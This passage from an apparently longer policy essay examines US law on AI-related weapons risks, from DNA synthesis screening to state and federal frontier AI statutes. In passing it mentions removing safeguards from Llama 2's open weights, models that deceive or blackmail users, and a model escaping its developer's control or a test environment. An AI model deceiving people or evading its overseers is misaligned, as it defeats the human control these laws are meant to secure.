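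Nuclear law goes furthest in controlling knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about how to design and make nuclear weapons and produce the material for them, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing a classified document. Read literally, the Act could cover a weapon design that an AI model derived from physics textbooks.

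### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government learned that *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance. He had pieced the account together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred publication.

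American courts almost never let the government stop a publication in advance. Warren thought that wrongly ruling against the magazine would curtail its freedom of speech, but that wrongly ruling against the government might help another country build a hydrogen bomb, a mistake that could be impossible to repair.

While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the article appeared that November. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction, or the idea of born-secret information, was constitutional.

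The *Progressive* case gives some support to AI rules aimed at the worst weapons, since a judge accepted that irreversible harm can justify an otherwise unlawful restriction on speech. But the ruling came from one trial judge and rested on a statute written for nuclear information. Biology has no equivalent of that statute's Restricted Data category, and creating one would put a large part of an open scientific literature under government control. The *Progressive* injunction also failed once a single other person published similar information.

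AI rules are easier to defend under the First Amendment when they govern a company's conduct. A duty to test a model or check a customer's identity resembles ordinary business regulation more than censorship. A ban on publishing a model's parameters is harder to defend. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but whether model parameters count as speech in the same way is unsettled.

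### Five places to intervene

Legislators could act at several points, starting before the model exists. For Stout, the hard question is where the risk attaches. Each option below targets the risk at a different step and fails in a different way.

Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Future of Life Institute would prohibit training on the most dangerous "dual-use research of concern", the official term for biological research that others could readily misuse. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity, prefer access controls that tighten with the sensitivity of a dataset, under a dedicated federal office. They would also make AI developers disclose more about the biological data they use. Such controls are most practical for data that few laboratories hold and can do little about papers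 that have been public for decades. How much filtering the data reduces a model's abilities is a separate technical question.

A law could instead require tests before release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or another federal body, set standards for biosecurity evaluations, and would require developers to keep monitoring for misuse and report incidents after release. Testing doesn't remove the dangers it finds, so legislators also have to decide what happens when a model fails. The Future of Life Institute would prohibit release unless the developer can prove that the model is safe. Harvard's Belfer Center has proposed licensed private auditors who would enforce safeguards against outcomes set by the government. This proposal is close to the private verification that Stout rejects.

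A developer can also build safeguards into the deployed model's service by training the model to refuse, running a second program that blocks dangerous answers, and watching accounts for suspicious patterns. These measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and remove its safeguards. Whitaker cites researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. He did not consider this a major problem in July 2024, because he thought models were not yet good enough to help make bioweapons. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) judges that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen, and cites controlled trials of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from AI compared with other tools.

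If developers checked their customers, a vaccine laboratory could prove its identity and purpose and get help that the model refuses to anonymous subscribers. The same checks could apply to automated "cloud" laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. The Cloud LAB Act, now before Congress, includes identity verification and secure access controls for them. But someone with a legitimate job can pass these checks. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

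Finally, a rule can control the physical supplies that an attacker needs. Such a rule works the same way whether the attacker learned the method from a commercial chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook, and it does not limit speech. For biological weapons, the most developed rule of this kind concerns synthetic DNA.

### How DNA screening works

Laboratories order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence of nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code, that they want made. Researchers can also print short pieces on a benchtop synthesizer. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, which showed that a person might not need a sample of a virus to make it. Private groups responded by developing screening software in the mid-2000s. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series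 of reactive steps by companies and the government.

In screening, software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is. If the sequence matches, someone should look at the order before the supplier ships it. The order may still be legitimate, since vaccine researchers need pieces of dangerous viruses.

The first US rules with any force came from President Biden's executive order on AI. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) required researchers, as a condition of federal life sciences funding, to buy from suppliers that screened. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers had to examine each stretch of 200 nucleotides and flag those that best matched a select agent or, for international orders, an agent on the government's export control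 list. They did not have to flag a sequence identical to one in an unregulated organism.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main changes. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who each customer is, alert the authorities to flagged orders and keep their records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.

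Under the old framework, suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids largely attested to their own compliance. Under the new policy, NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with simulated attacks. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. A researcher who buys from a supplier not on that list can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

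Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant orders part of a viral gene. Its supplier has to screen the order and confirm who is buying. A start-up funded only by private investors can order the same piece from a supplier that checks nothing. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

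王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports American scientists' reactions to the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but pointed out that an attacker might split an order for short fragments among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only to newly made benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require it. She added that people can alter DNA in many ways without having it synthesised. Drew Endy of Stanford called verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

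### The bills on DNA synthesis

Congress could extend screening to private buyers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in January by Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would cover every company that synthesises and sells DNA, or sells synthesis machines, to people in the United States, regardless of how the buyer is funded. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years.

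The bill, S. 3741, also addresses split orders, in which parts of one dangerous sequence are bought from different companies. To help detect them, suppliers could submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system, in a form that protects customers' privacy. Auditors would run surprise tests with simulated dangerous orders. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to correct the problem, after which a court could award damages of up to $750,000 against a company or $500,000 against an individual. A large supplier would probably be hurt more by losing federally funded customers, who could buy only from compliant companies.

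| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases it covers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Anyone in the United States |
| What suppliers screen | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more | Sequences on a Commerce Department list |
| Who checks suppliers | Mostly the suppliers themselves | NIST | Auditors, with surprise tests |
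| Main sanction | Buyers' eligibility for funding | Loss of funding, for up to five years | Damages of up to $750,000 |
| Status in December 2026 | Replaced | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 | In committee |

S. 3741 doesn't cover sales to foreign customers or firms that resell DNA made by someone else. It would replace only voluntary federal guidance, so the November policy, which is binding on grantees, might stay in force and leave suppliers with two sets of rules. A House bill, H.R. 10197, has been in the Energy and Commerce Committee since 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills, extend them to resellers and foreign customers, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will almost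 certainly have to start again.

The proposal that has advanced furthest, H.R. 3029, is much more modest. It would support NIST's work on screening standards without requiring any supplier to use them. The House passed it, and the Senate received it on 21 July. BillTrack50 lists an authorisation of $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031, which might ease Endy's worry if Congress appropriates the money. PRIA's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers* records that New York's Assembly passed a bill on gene synthesis in March, but the bill went to a Senate committee.

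Organised industry opposition does not explain the slow progress. NTI notes that major American synthesis companies support a law covering the whole market, because responsible suppliers now compete with firms that skip the expense of screening. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, together with Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) says that the foundation's scholars helped organise the letter. Hammond argued for comprehensive deregulation at the same institute, so at least on DNA it follows both halves of his formula. Franz's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (2026), published by another free-market think tank, also supports universal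 rules, on economic as well as security grounds.

A national law can't control foreign suppliers that sell only abroad. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects many of them to adopt screening anyway to gain access to the American market, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. That risk deserves attention when the largest suppliers are among the law's main supporters.

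### From the Romney framework to narrower AI bills

Proposals to put CBRN duties on AI developers have fared worse than proposals on DNA. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework limited to "extreme" biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in one of those fields. It would not have covered a biased hiring model or a chatbot that gave bad financial advice.

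The senators proposed controls at three stages. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have had to report big purchases and check their customers. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before training a covered model and build in safeguards against the listed threats. They would also have needed a licence before release, and the licensing body could have considered only those threats. The licence might have allowed open release of a low-risk model but limited a riskier one to vetted customers.

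The rule covered a narrow subject but used a demanding method. In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan turned it into a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later, and Romney retired.

The AI bills confined to biological danger would require much less. In their survey of legislation, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list a 2023 proposal for a federal assessment of how AI affects biosecurity, and S. 501 in the current Congress, which would require the health department to write a strategy on public health threats from AI. Neither had received a committee markup or a floor vote by August 2026. Meanwhile, duties on model developers have moved into broader frontier legislation such as the FRONTIER Act, so most of the proposed duties that concern only biological weapons would fall on DNA suppliers.

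That division makes some sense because screening catches an order whatever model the buyer used. But it leaves a gap when an attacker doesn't need synthetic DNA. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose closing this gap with federal rules for models and automated laboratories that exceed thresholds of both computing power and biological capability. A capability threshold could cover a small model trained on biological data, which a computing threshold of 10^26 operations would miss.

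### Where materials are scarce and where knowledge is

The obstacles to acquiring a weapon are quite different for each of the four CBRN categories. A rule on AI models can restrict access to knowledge and advice, so it helps most where these are hard to get.

Nuclear weapons require highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make and which governments guard. Design knowledge is a smaller obstacle. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. Without the material, a terrorist group could do little with such a design. AI help might matter more to a government that already has an enrichment programme and needs to solve engineering problems.

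Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, require even less expertise. In 1987 scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine without knowing what it contained, and four people died. Locking up and tracking such sources therefore does much more to prevent harm than restricting a chatbot. But licensing works only if regulators check applicants properly. In 2007 undercover investigators from the US Congress's audit office obtained a genuine licence for radioactive sources in the name of a sham company, which is a good argument for the surprise tests in S. 3741.

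Treaty controls restrict the most useful ingredients for chemical weapons, but many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses. Making and spreading a nerve agent also takes skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a lot of money, yet its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people, far fewer than such an agent could kill. Expert advice could have made the attack worse, so knowledge needs protection as well as ingredients.

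For biological weapons, knowledge and practical skill matter most. A pathogen reproduces itself, so an attacker can start with a small amount, and the equipment is common in universities and companies. Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe biological risk as a hybrid of nuclear and cyber risk because it is potentially catastrophic but the capabilities are spread across many private actors.

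| Domain | Main bottleneck | Most useful control | Likely value of restricting AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissile material | Guarding uranium and plutonium | Low for terrorists, higher for states |
| Radiological | Strong radioactive sources | Licensing and securing sources | Low |
| Chemical | Both ingredients and skill | Controls on ingredients | Moderate |
| Biological | Knowledge and laboratory skill | DNA screening and model safeguards together | High |

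The case for AI restrictions is mainly about biological misuse and secondarily about chemical misuse. A law that required equal effort on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would therefore waste some of that effort.

### Objections to weapons rules

Scientists have good reason to fear that such rules will slow their work. A model that refuses every question about a virus is useless to people developing a vaccine against it, and Esvelt expects the new DNA policy to add greatly to the workload of universities' biosafety officers. S. 3741 addresses part of this problem with quicker review for established institutions and exemptions for clearly harmless sequences. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) includes among its goals for 2030 cheap and easy access for legitimate customers and screening by more than 80% of suppliers. Independent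 researchers and small companies may still have trouble, because fast-track systems favour people affiliated with universities. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that delays also harm security, because the same research produces tests, drugs and vaccines for the next outbreak.

Lists of dangerous things go out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its strictest list only in 2019, the year after an attacker used one in Salisbury, England. The treaty's general ban on chemicals intended as weapons already covered them, which is why a list works best as a supplement to a general prohibition. DNA screening can't rely on intended purpose, because the software has only the sequence to check, and AI tools may design a harmful protein that doesn't resemble any listed one. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore want suppliers to screen for what a sequence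 does as well as what it resembles. S. 3741 would allow rapid provisional additions to the screening list and fund research on predicting function from sequence. These predictions will be uncertain, so they are likely to flag more innocent orders.

Outsiders can't judge a test of whether an AI model helps people build weapons unless they know its questions, but publishing the questions and the answers that got past the safeguards could help an attacker. For DNA orders, Monrad and colleagues want to keep criminals from easily telling which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. The government's public list of approved suppliers undermines that aim, because anyone can see which companies are missing from it, and private buyers may still use those companies. If every supplier screened orders, this conflict would largely disappear. For AI models, officials could publish overall pass rates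 and testing methods while letting auditors with security clearance see the details. The public would still have to trust the auditors, and a company could cite national security to hide a poor result.

Narrow rules on weapons also don't address AI's other harms, and critics worry that politicians will pass a law about nerve agents, consider AI regulated and do nothing more. That criticism is fair for a bill that pairs weapons rules with preemption of state laws on other harms, but it doesn't apply to S. 3741, which leaves discrimination, consumer and privacy law unchanged.

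Within biosecurity, Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against an engineered pathogen that evaded every check or a natural one that no AI rule could have prevented.

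## The case for general duties on the largest developers

DNA screening and vaccines protect people from pathogens, but they don't stop a model from breaking into hospital networks or escaping its developer's control. Supporters of general duties would regulate the companies whose models might cause any of these dangers, instead of writing a separate law for each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that build frontier models. The law would apply only to these few firms, and each would have to assess and manage all the catastrophic risks its work creates.

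General duties are practical because the dangers overlap. A thief who copies a model's parameters could use them for weapons advice or for cyberattacks, and the same security measures prevent both. Some risks also come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that has no secret information about biological threats, and a much weaker model that has such information. Tests of either model alone might reveal little danger, but the two together could be dangerous.

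### Why the company and not the use or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan chose their company-based trigger partly because they think rules on uses burden the people who adopt AI. Under the Texas bill HB 1709, an employer who asked a chatbot to help draft a job description might have had to give the state an impact assessment. The employer would also have had to answer technical questions about the model, which experts themselves struggle to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such duties to deter some firms from using AI and to lead others to leave every decision about it to senior managers. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who found that general-purpose technologies bring most of their economic benefit when many people experiment with them.

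Rules on uses also come too late for some dangers. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, its customers can't detect or correct that. They may also be the people it deceives or blackmails, so it makes little sense to regulate such behavior through duties on them.

This argument is persuasive for frontier models but much less so for narrow systems such as a bank's loan software, which Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude from their proposal. HB 1709 is also an easy bill to criticize, since a better-drafted rule on AI use would burden fewer employers.

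Their objection to compute thresholds rests on an example from September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly took far fewer operations than the bill's threshold of 10^26. Models of this kind also do better with more time to work through a problem, but a training threshold doesn't count that extra computing because it happens after training.

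Even training compute is hard to count. Developers use models to generate training data, and lawmakers have to decide whether to count the compute used for that. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, so lawmakers also have to decide whether to count the repeated part twice. A model above the threshold might also design a more efficient successor that falls below it. Two states could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

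Later laws address part of this criticism. The federal FRONTIER Act and SB 53 also count the later stages of training, so they would cover a large model that gained much of its skill in those stages, but they would still miss a small one like o1-mini. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that an overly broad definition imposes unnecessary rules on fairly benign models.

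If a legislature applied the law to any model with a demonstrably dangerous ability instead of using proxies, a company could stay exempt by not testing for that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this incentive would be especially harmful while the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about AI risks.

Some proponents of general duties prefer to identify the largest developers by annual research spending, because it changes more slowly than models do and is easier for generalist officials to follow. They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, while a drugmaker's later conduct rarely makes a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. AI developers keep changing, monitoring and defending their models against attack, so their conduct matters all the time.

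A company-based law can also cover failures that no test of a model would find, such as careless storage of an important algorithm or poor vetting of staff with access to it. And it avoids disputes about when an updated model becomes a new one, since the developer can report regularly on everything it is building.

### A dangerous start-up and a harmless giant

Suppose a start-up spends $40 million on a model of viral genomes and discovers that the model can suggest changes that would make a virus more contagious. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause wouldn't apply, because its threshold is $1 billion a year. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't apply either if the model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

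Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger could miss such cases if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. They reply that the largest developers would still create their own risks and need special rules. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else, though they would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. DNA screening and the biological capability threshold that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose fit the start-up much better than any spending trigger.

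A crude trigger is easier to defend when the duties are light. Suppose a large company spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose models that turn out to be good only at marketing copy and customer service. Because the clause depends on the aim of the research, not on how dangerous the results are, it still covers this company. If compliance costs $5 million a year, covering the company by mistake costs it 0.25% of its research budget. If the law required site licences and continuous inspections, as nuclear regulation does, the same mistake would be very expensive.

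A company might also try to avoid these duties by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in areas such as banking and labour law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think that evasion by so few well-known firms would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act still needs a better definition of related companies. It counts spending by "affiliates", but its definition mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, though legislators could easily fix this before a vote.

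### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or comparable disasters such as $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators then moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy.

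California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a CBRN weapon, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", as quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, so a large developer whose published framework dealt only with weapons would not satisfy the law.

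SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, and it protects certain employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, an early version applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. It would have required them to publish a safety protocol and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which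 is shorter than SB 53's, and creates an oversight office.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislators also removed an audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Illinois adopted one in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the Illinois law, SB 315, closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two but requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

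| Law or bill | Who has the full duties | What it adds | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Reasonable care, ban on unreasonably risky releases | Damages and civil penalties | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force |
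| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds | Incident reports within 72 hours, oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same thresholds | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers above 10^26 operations, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | Licensed verifiers, emergency orders | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | In committee |

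*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. John Bailey, who compared the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both may be right, but the CSIS finding shows only which bills can pass. A bill that requires companies to do what they already do will meet less resistance whether or not it makes anyone safer.

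### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The federal bill is stronger than the state laws in several ways. It grew out of the June draft of the Great American AI Act, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers and adds duties at each one:

- Every frontier developer, meaning one that has trained or started training a model above 10^26 operations, must publish a report with each new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
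- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and comply with it, pay for a yearly audit, register with the government, and report on risks from its internal use of models.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its precautions are good enough.

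Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a trigger based only on the company, but the FRONTIER Act applies only to companies that have started training a model above 10^26 operations. A company that spends $20 billion on AI without doing so has no duties under it. The Act's revenue test creates another gap, because a laboratory with rich investors could spend $5 billion on a frontier model before selling anything and have only the lightest duties. SB 53 has the same gap, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover the laboratory if it spent over $1 billion in a year.

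The bill separates outside checks by auditors from those by verifiers. Suppose a company's framework promises that two biologists will spend two days testing whether each new model provides help with pathogens. An auditor can confirm that they did, but only a verifier has to judge whether two days is enough. Verifiers would report at least every six months, and the company would have 14 days to explain how it will respond. The public would see a redacted version.

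The Commerce Department would license private organisations as verifiers. Stout's objection that companies would pay their own judges applies here. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected. But the bill also gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits after a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The immunity may attract more verifiers to a risky business, but it makes losing a licence almost the only penalty for careless work. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification model, supports the bill.

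The largest difference from state law is that the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the company can demand a hearing at which the government must justify it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Anyone who wilfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

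This would be the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause seems designed to prevent improvised measures like the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, but it wouldn't stop an administration that gave another reason. Except on constitutional claims, courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one had followed. A company could therefore lose access to its main product for weeks with no hearing except before the department that issued the order.

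The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but never lower them. This would protect smaller companies from the gradual expansion that some supporters of deregulation fear. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

States might not be able to fill the gap either. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill would preempt. The bill's limits on states refer to developers of any AI model, but its definition of catastrophic risk refers to frontier models. A court would therefore have to decide whether a state could still require safety reports from the start-up with the viral genome model. State attorneys general could still receive federal incident reports and sue for penalties.

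The FRONTIER Act also has no section against retaliation towards AI whistleblowers, though its predecessor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had one. This is a serious omission because officials and verifiers will often depend on employees to tell them what a company has left out of its reports.

### Cantwell's framework and the next Congress

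H.R. 9925 has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July as the latest action. Like the DNA bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed her own framework for frontier AI in October. Responding for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) accepts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it is a single statute that preempts state law. He thinks the American experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

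For frontier models, though, the three state laws are fairly similar. They share their main thresholds and definitions, so a developer can prepare one framework and adjust the reporting deadlines. Illinois has also planned for a federal law. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that a company can satisfy the state by complying with substantially equivalent federal requirements, but a company that then fails to meet a designated federal standard also violates Illinois law. Londono's argument is stronger as a warning about the future, because a fourth state could choose different thresholds and definitions.

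In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members of the Congress that meets in January to want heavy-handed rules, but points out that their bills must survive a veto from a president who prefers a light touch. He sees this as a chance for a modest compromise. A new version of the FRONTIER Act could be that compromise, although its emergency powers go well beyond what Cato usually accepts.

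### Disclosure without a power to stop release

The state laws let a company write its own safety framework and penalise it for breaking its promises, so a company that promises little is unlikely to be penalised. The Illinois audits have the same weakness, since auditors check compliance with the company's own standards.

Akerman, a law firm, compares SB 315 to federal securities law, under which companies disclose their risks and buyers decide for themselves. Disclosure can protect investors because they can decline to buy, but a person who stops using a model after reading a worrying safety report is no safer from an epidemic that another customer uses it to start.

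Defenders reply that governments don't yet know enough to write better rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, that early rules may lock in ineffective policies but waiting may leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence, because companies have to disclose how they manage risks and officials can check those disclosures. They regard the law as a first step and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents.

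That is a good defence of the law if the evidence is usable. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, finds that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. If a model breaks out of a test environment and the company reports it on time but has already deleted the logs, officials learn that it happened but can't find out why. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to keep audit reports for years, but it has no similar rule for incident logs.

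The federal emergency power only partly answers the objection. A developer could still release a model and publish its risk report at the same time, so officials might learn of a danger only when the public did. An emergency order would then come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Frazier's proposal to vet the most capable models before release would solve this problem, but it would also delay safe models.

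In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (AEI, 2026), Howell adds that developers can't manage the risks alone and shouldn't have to. A developer can make its model refuse to write malicious software, but it can't repair a hospital's outdated network. Howell considers managing risks in the industries that use AI to be as important as managing the risks of frontier models, which is a reason to keep sectoral rules alongside duties on developers.

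### Who benefits from the size limits

Another worry is that large companies can comply with these duties more easily than smaller rivals can. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* suggests that support from large firms may add to this worry, because expensive compliance could keep competitors out. Some people who shaped the debate have also moved to those firms. Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, now works at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, has joined Anthropic.

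The main reply to the claim that large developers want these laws as protection from competitors is that the laws apply only above a certain size. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says that linking coverage to large research investments spares start-ups. A company that pays for audits its smaller rivals don't need is at a slight disadvantage. Lobbying also helped to remove New York's audit requirement, which would be surprising if the industry wanted such laws for protection.

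The worry that safety duties entrench incumbents is more convincing for companies just reaching a threshold. A developer whose AI spending passes $1 billion while it is still losing money has to publish a framework and hire auditors within months, while its established rivals already have staff for both. The FRONTIER Act's tiers soften this by imposing the most expensive duty, continuous verification, only on companies that have spent ten times as much. Incumbents could still benefit if customers began to require a verifier's approval, because smaller developers would then have to pay for verification that the law doesn't require of them.

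### How careful is careful enough

Critics of SB 1047 and the early RAISE Act objected to words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "unreasonable", because a company can't be sure what a court will decide they mean. But American law has long used reasonable care as a standard, because legislators can't list every precaution in every trade. The defence of the RAISE Act in Lawfare makes the more political argument that if laws like this fail, the likely result is a worse law or none.

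The state laws mostly avoid the problem by letting each company define its own precautions. The FRONTIER Act brings it back by requiring verifiers to decide whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

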